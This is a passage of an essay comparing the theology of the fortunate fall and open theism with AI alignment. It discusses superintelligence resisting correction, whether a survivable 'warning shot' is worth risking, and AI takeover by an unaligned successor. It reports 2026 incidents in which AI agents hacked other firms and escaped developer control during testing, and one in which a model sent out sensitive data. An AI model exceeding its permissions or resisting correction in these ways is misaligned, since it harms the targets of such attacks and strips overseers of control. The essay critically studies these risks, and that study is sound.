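Frederick Struckmeyer, in *God and Gamesmanship* (1971), compared the fall to the unwanted results that might come from intelligent machines. He found it hard to say what losing would mean for God, but supposed it would include having some of his wishes frustrated, such as the wish that everybody should repent. He cites John Custance, who gave the Devil perhaps an even chance of frustrating God's plans but thought the odds had since moved against the Devil. A God who loses in this sense is disappointed but keeps all the power he started with, whereas developers who lost to a superintelligence would not get another chance.

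Others have since made the comparison more briefly. The Jewish Journal's *Can We Train This Cute Baby Tiger* likens the dilemma of AI's makers to God's in Genesis, when Adam and Eve ate the fruit and gained more brainpower than he had intended. In the satire *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, God defends human beings to Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, as a developer might defend a language model. Iblis complains that human ethics break down in any situation slightly different from the ones people were trained on. God replies that Iblis is looking at an obsolete version. Developers can give the same answer only while they can still release another version.

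### A God who takes risks

Open theists are Christians and other believers who think that God took a risk when he made free creatures. In their view, there is no fact yet about what a person will freely choose tomorrow, so even an all-knowing God cannot know it. In a 1999 review of *The God Who Risks*, Paul Helm calls the opposite view of providence "riskless" for God.

John Sanders wrote the book that Helm was reviewing. His later chapter, *Divine Suffering in Open Theism* (2008), describes a God who has kept all his power but does not use all of it, because he wants people to love him and love cannot be forced. This God sets the general rules and lets people settle many of the details. When they do something he did not want, he changes his plans. In one of Sanders's examples, Moses gives God several reasons why he is the wrong man to lead the Israelites out of Egypt, and God eventually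 lets Moses's brother Aaron do the public speaking.

Sanders rejects the happy fall. God did not want Adam to sin, and Sanders thinks that many evils serve no greater good. He still expects God to defeat evil in the end, and expects the redeemed to ask God to settle their characters so that they never sin again. This resembles Augustine's second freedom, except that people have to request it. Sanders bases his confidence on Christ and on God's record of keeping his promises, which is reassuring but weaker than the guarantee Augustine's God could give.

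Grössl quotes Sanders's *The God Who Risks* (2007) as saying that God "could simply put an end to his project and halt all sin now", which means God has kept an off switch. The stricter open theists object that people are not really free if God can take their freedom back whenever they misuse it. Those who think God kept the switch have to explain why he does not use it to stop a genocide, when limiting the freedom of a few people could save that of many. Developers do not usually build a model hoping it will love them, so they have less reason to give up the switch.

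Even a God who is willing to intervene may find it harder as time goes on. Grössl suggests that God could intervene much more often when there were only a few early humans, each with a little freedom, than he can now that there are billions of people whose choices affect one another. Developers could face a practical version of this problem, since it is easier to shut down one AI in a laboratory than thousands of copies that hospitals and banks depend on.

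Grössl thinks that God does best to act through people who freely let him. God needed people's cooperation even to become man, including that of Mary and many generations of Israelites before her. He therefore could not guarantee a redemption. On this account, the people God works through are sinners too, so his means of repair has the same fault as what he is repairing. Developers who use one AI to correct another run a similar risk, because both may have the same fault.

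Open theists disagree about how large God's risk was. According to Grössl, Gregory Boyd thinks God could guarantee some of the central events of Christ's life and death, whereas Grössl thinks it was possible that the world would not be saved. Grössl also quotes Ryan Mullins and Emanuela Sani, who want open theists to stop playing up the risks God takes and start explaining how he manages them. Their complaint is reasonable, since people would ask the same of anyone else who took risks with other people's lives.

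None of these writers thinks that God risks losing the ability to respond. In *Putting God at Risk* (1999), a critique of Sanders, Ardel Caneday quotes Sanders as saying that God "leaves himself open to being despised, rejected, and crucified". Christians believe that people did crucify God, and that he recovered even from that.

### Four makers compared

Wiener and Struckmeyer wrote about God and the makers of machines in general. But Augustine's God is in a different position from Sanders's, and a company that finds a fault in today's AI is in a different position from one that faces a hostile superintelligence. The five conditions show where they differ:

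| Condition | All-powerful God | Risk-taking God | Developers of weaker AI | Developers facing a superintelligence that resists them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker or ally survives | Always | Always | Almost certainly | Perhaps not |
| Someone notices in time | Yes, before it happens | Yes, as it happens | Sometimes only months later | Perhaps not |
| More power than the creature | Always | Always, but he holds some back | Usually | No |
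| Knows a remedy | Always | Always has another plan | For faults they can measure | Only remedies that nobody has tested on such an AI |
| Unbroken means of repair | Always | Yes, but he relies partly on people, who may refuse | Usually, by retraining or going back to an old copy | The AI has reason to break it |
| Chance of another try (*s*) | 1 | 1 | Close to 1 | Possibly close to 0 |

Both Gods can always try again. If *s* is 1, the formula implies that they will eventually succeed, as long as each attempt has some fixed chance of working and there is no limit on attempts. Applied to each person separately, this is roughly Origen's hope that God will restore everyone.

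Christians who reject that hope usually reject one of the formula's assumptions. Aquinas thought death fixes a person's will, which makes *p* zero from then on. Clark Pinnock, an open theist whom Grössl quotes, thought people's choices harden into habits and their habits into character, leaving them fewer and fewer real options. So a God who can always recover from a failure may still lose particular people for ever, and may have far fewer chances with each of them than with humanity as a whole.

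The two columns for developers are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* warns that people may not know when the first critical try is happening. They might keep experimenting as though they could survive any failure when they no longer could.

The last column also assumes that the superintelligence resists correction. If it were "corrigible", meaning that it let people correct it, they would no longer need more power than it had, and it might even help them find the remedy. Its makers could then try again even if they had given it some wrong goals, so corrigibility would raise *s* even if *p* stayed low. But they would have to get corrigibility right the first time, because a superintelligence without it would not let them add it later.

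## Would a survivable AI disaster be fortunate, and may one be risked in that hope?

A maker who recovers from a failure has not necessarily gained from it. When OpenAI repaired its server in July 2026, it only got back what it thought it had in the spring, so the repair hardly made the failure fortunate.

People who hope for such a gain from AI usually have in mind a warning shot, a survivable failure that shows a danger early enough for people to act on it. They hope, without wanting anyone to be hurt, that the fright would make companies and governments take precautions they would otherwise put off, and that this would prevent something much worse.

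### Lifeboats

Disasters do sometimes lead to better safety rules. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 with lifeboat places for only about half the people aboard, and around 1,500 of them died. Less than two years later, the main seafaring countries agreed on rules that included a lifeboat place for everyone.

Those rules may by now have saved more people than drowned on the *Titanic*, but they are different people, and a memorial does not compensate the dead. Adams objected that a God who ruins some people's lives for the sake of a better world has not been good to those people. The same objection applies to calling a shipwreck fortunate.

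A disaster also deserves credit only for the safety improvements that people would not have made without it. Before the *Titanic* sank, anyone could have counted its lifeboats and passengers and found that it had too few boats.

People can also apply a lesson badly. The owners of the *Eastland*, a Chicago excursion steamer, added lifeboats and rafts as the rules grew stricter, which made an unsteady ship more top-heavy. In July 1915 it rolled over beside its dock, and 844 people died.

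### What changed after the break-ins

The break-ins of 2026 are a fair test of the hope, because they frightened people without killing anyone. The best evidence that they changed an important person's mind comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. That September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. One of his reasons was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors.

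He admitted that the attack was easy to dismiss, since it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he thought a more capable swarm of agents with no worse aims could have caused a catastrophe, and he feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. The agents belonged to a competitor, but he said every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and the evaluators had begun work by November.

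Amodei also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to show much about the dangers of later ones. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a problem for anyone hoping for a warning shot, because the AI that causes it has to be weak enough for people to survive, yet similar enough to a dangerous AI for them to learn something useful.

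In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

California's response also plainly followed from the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the attack and came to regard it as "entirely foreseeable". He sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. If he is right, nobody outside the company knew about most of these warnings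 until the state asked.

The state wants court orders to stop the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. A thousand violations would therefore cost OpenAI $5 million in penalties, which would do little to deter it. The court orders could matter more. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it. That may well be true, but it isn't reassuring.

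The European Union has moved more slowly. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described an inquiry by the EU's AI Office into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and a dispute among lawyers over whether the EU's AI Act covers such cases. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

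### Harder cases

The cause of the agreement between the United States and China is less clear. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) adds that President Trump was meanwhile resisting calls to slow AI down, arguing that this would help China catch up. Later that week the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

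Bessent told Axios that the talks had covered uncontrolled agents, so the summer's break-ins may have helped. But when he explained why China had come to take the danger seriously, he said instead that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped make the Chinese realise how powerful the technology was (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

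The channel may not do very much, since even a working one would only let one government tell the other that something had gone wrong. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for either side to use it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that such talks must not "drift toward global governance". According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan on 10 November.

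At the end of September, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

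Anthropic's delay is the most puzzling case. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* as saying that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". A commenter there says Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making AI more capable to making it safer.

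This need not contradict what Amodei said in September, when he named the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down. A man who gives up smoking after his brother's heart attack can truthfully say that he didn't quit because of trouble with his own heart. The attack probably helped persuade Amodei that companies should go more slowly, and Anthropic later chose to delay in keeping with that view. But by his own account, the six-week delay was not a direct response to an incident.

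The incidents clearly led to a lawsuit and an inquiry, helped to change one chief executive's mind, and may have contributed to some promises between governments. OpenAI also said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. These gains are real, but the world ends up safer only if precautions grow faster than the danger, and Amodei's other reason for slowing down was that they were growing more slowly.

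### The price of a lesson

If a better warning shot would do more, it might seem worth risking one. Hardly anyone proposes to cause a disaster on purpose, but a developer might be tempted to run a test that would otherwise seem too dangerous, reasoning that a failure would at least alert people to the danger.

Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Say that the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe is 20 per cent if no warning comes, and 10 per cent after a warning that people survive. Let *u* be the chance that the failure meant as a warning turns out to be one that nobody can recover from. If the failure happens, the total chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe is:

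*u* + (1 − *u*) × 0.1

The total is less than 20 per cent only if *u* is below one in nine, or about 11 per cent. If *u* were 1 per cent, the total would be about 11 per cent, and a hard-headed person might think the disaster worth it. If *u* were 15 per cent, the total would be 23.5 per cent.

The sum leaves out everyone the survivable disaster kills. It also depends on somebody knowing *u*, but people who badly needed a warning would not understand the danger well enough to tell how large a disaster they were risking.

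### Shall we continue in sin?

Christians met this kind of reasoning long before the Exsultet. In his letter to the Romans, Paul writes that where sin increased, grace increased even more, a line Aquinas later quoted beside the happy fault. Paul saw that someone might take this as a reason to keep sinning, and he rejected it: "Shall we continue in sin, that grace may abound? God forbid" (Romans 6:1–2, King James Version).

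Paul stands by what he said about grace, but asks how Christians, who have died to sin, can go on living in it. He objects that somebody who sins in order to receive more grace has misunderstood what grace is for, not that the plan would fail. Such a person is like a man who insults his wife because he enjoys making up. Three chapters earlier, Paul complains that people slander him by claiming he teaches "Let us do evil, that good may come", so the inference was already causing him trouble.

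Paul's answer shows that a believer can be glad of what came of the fall and still refuse to repeat it, because nobody can now change the fall, but a person can still choose not to do the same thing again.

But Paul is writing about sin, and taking a risk, as surgeons do every day, is not always a sin. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes a serious case for taking some risks with AI. He thinks the odds depend on how carefully people build it, so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He expects great benefits, especially in medicine, and fears that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

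Paul's verse does not apply to that argument, because Amodei is counting the benefits of success. A surgeon may accept a small chance of killing a patient because the operation will probably cure him, but she may not accept a larger chance on the grounds that others could learn from his death. If a company counts the benefits of its own failure as a reason to risk one, its reasoning is much closer to the plan Paul rejected.

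The surgeon also asks her patient's permission first. Most of the people whom a dangerous AI would put at risk have never agreed to that risk, and they would have no say in what others learned from their deaths. Bessent told Axios that AI executives who warn that they could lose control of their models "should slow down."

### The tempter's best argument

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford scholar who later wrote the Narnia books, gave the argument from the fortunate fall to a devil in his novel *Perelandra* (1943). A philologist named Ransom travels to Venus and finds a world that has not fallen. Its first woman, the Green Lady, lives on floating islands, and God has forbidden her and her husband to stay overnight on the fixed land. The devil arrives in the body of Weston, a physicist, and spends days trying to persuade her to disobey.

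The tempter tells her that disobedience on Earth brought God to live there as a man, and that Ransom dare not deny it. She asks Ransom whether this is true. He cannot deny it, because he is a Christian and believes it.

Ransom answers that of course good came of it, since no creature can defeat God. Whatever the Lady does, God will make good of it, but "not the good He had prepared for you if you had obeyed Him," which would be lost for ever. He adds that nobody has seen what Earth's first couple lost, and that for some people no good came of that couple's sin or ever will. When he asks the devil what joy he got from God's becoming a man, the devil throws back his head and howls.

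This is a better reply than a flat denial would have been. Ransom grants everything the deacon sings at Easter, but not that people are better off than they would have been. He can't compare the two histories because he has seen only one. The Lady is being asked to give up a good God has promised her for one she knows only from a stranger's description.

People who hope for a warning shot are in a similar position. After a disaster, they would see the new laws and the safer machines but not what careful people might have built if nothing had gone wrong, so they would tend to give the disaster too much credit.

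Ransom gives up arguing with the devil and fights him to the death, and in the end the Lady and her husband obey. They receive the fixed land anyway, as Augustine thought Adam would have received the better freedom if he had obeyed. The husband says that they have learned about evil, though not in the way the tempter wanted, and that they know it better for having stayed awake. Researchers who make small models misaligned in a laboratory are trying to learn in something like this way, or at least in a way that does not require victims.

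Lewis chose how events on his invented planet turned out, so the novel cannot prove that obedience is always the better choice. But it does show why the argument from the fortunate fall is more persuasive as a reason for gratitude than as advice about what to do.

### Would a great mind be a good one?

Some religious writers think the danger of failure is smaller than the one-shot argument suggests, because they expect very high intelligence to tend towards goodness. Micah Redding, director of the Christian Transhumanist Association, argues this in his talk *Playing God*. He says that Catholic and Orthodox thought rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent being can pursue any goal. He quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who holds that the better a rational will understands the good, the more it desires that good.

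Satan is an obvious difficulty. Redding answers that Satan is something more like a parasite or a virus, not a superintelligence. In Dante's hell, Satan is a monster frozen in ice, whose beating wings make the cold that holds him there.

It is a good image, but Redding is too quick to call this the consensus. Aquinas thought that demons were much cleverer than humans, and explained their fixed wills partly by how well their minds worked. The word "intelligence" is also ambiguous. If it means wisdom, which includes loving what is good, an intelligent machine would be good by definition. But the one-shot argument concerns a machine that is good at getting what it wants, which could overpower people without being wise.

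Redding thinks the values developers write into an AI would be lost over a few generations, and that developers should instead involve it in relationships of reason, communication and trust.

*A Rapid Acent to Superintelligence is Humanity’s Safest Harbor* (2026), a post on another Christian transhumanist blog, draws the bolder conclusion that people should make the transition as fast as possible, as if walking across hot coals. It argues that a slow race would leave rival states fighting with half-clever, misaligned machines, whereas a superintelligence would discover that domination is a mistake and have its own "come-to-Jesus moment".

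Even if that is true, the machine would have to pass through the half-clever stage on the way, and we don't know how long that stage would last, whereas someone walking on coals can see how wide the bed is. And if the writer is wrong about where intelligence leads, going faster would leave people less time to find out.

Other Christians want speed only up to a point. Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), by the theologian Ted Peters, quotes an open letter to Trump from evangelical and other Christian leaders, which Peters also signed. The signatories want the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" and produce tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". That would let people seek many of the benefits without trying to build the dangerous machines, if developers can keep the tools from becoming such machines.

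Pope Leo XIV emphasizes human choice in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on AI, where he writes that humanity faces "a pivotal choice". In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, the ethicist Gregory Kaebnick explains that Leo considers AI neither evil in itself nor morally neutral, and believes people need laws strong enough to curb the power it gives. Kaebnick contrasts this with the view of a founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers, who compared the arrival of AI to the Second Coming. Believers can say that God and goodness are inseparable, but Kaebnick sees no reason to say this of AI, since nothing would become good just because an AI chose it.

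*Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (Amo Usanos and Farrugia, 2026) quotes Leo as saying that innovation can be "a human form of participation in the divine act of creation". People who share in a creator's work presumably share responsibility for it. In October, according to Catholic World News, Leo told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. A developer who took this seriously could not blame the machine for a disaster, and could hardly plan on God making something good of it.

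### A worthy successor

Suppose an AI that does not share human aims takes over for good. Its makers have failed, and no human can ever put things right. In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano asked whether such an AI might still be a good successor, meaning one to which it would be reasonable to hand over the universe. It might have a life worth living, or care about things that people would admire if they understood them.

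If so, a failure could be final for human beings and still have some value. In Augustine's account, God replaced the fallen angels with people, whereas here the AI would replace its makers.

Christiano took the question seriously but was not very hopeful about the answer. He noticed that people who expect to approve of whatever AI does tend to think of it as humanity's child. He thought it would be just as accurate to compare it with the companies people create, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. That might be valuable too, but not obviously. He wanted people to work out which AIs would be good successors, partly because a good successor might be easier to build than an AI that shares human aims.

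That is a reason to investigate before handing anything over. It doesn't justify taking a chance on whatever a failed attempt at alignment produces, just as the existence of good adoptive parents doesn't justify leaving a baby on a random doorstep. All of the good would also go to someone other than the people who lose their lives or their say in the future. And an AI that had just pushed those people aside against their will would have given them some reason to doubt that it was the worthy kind.
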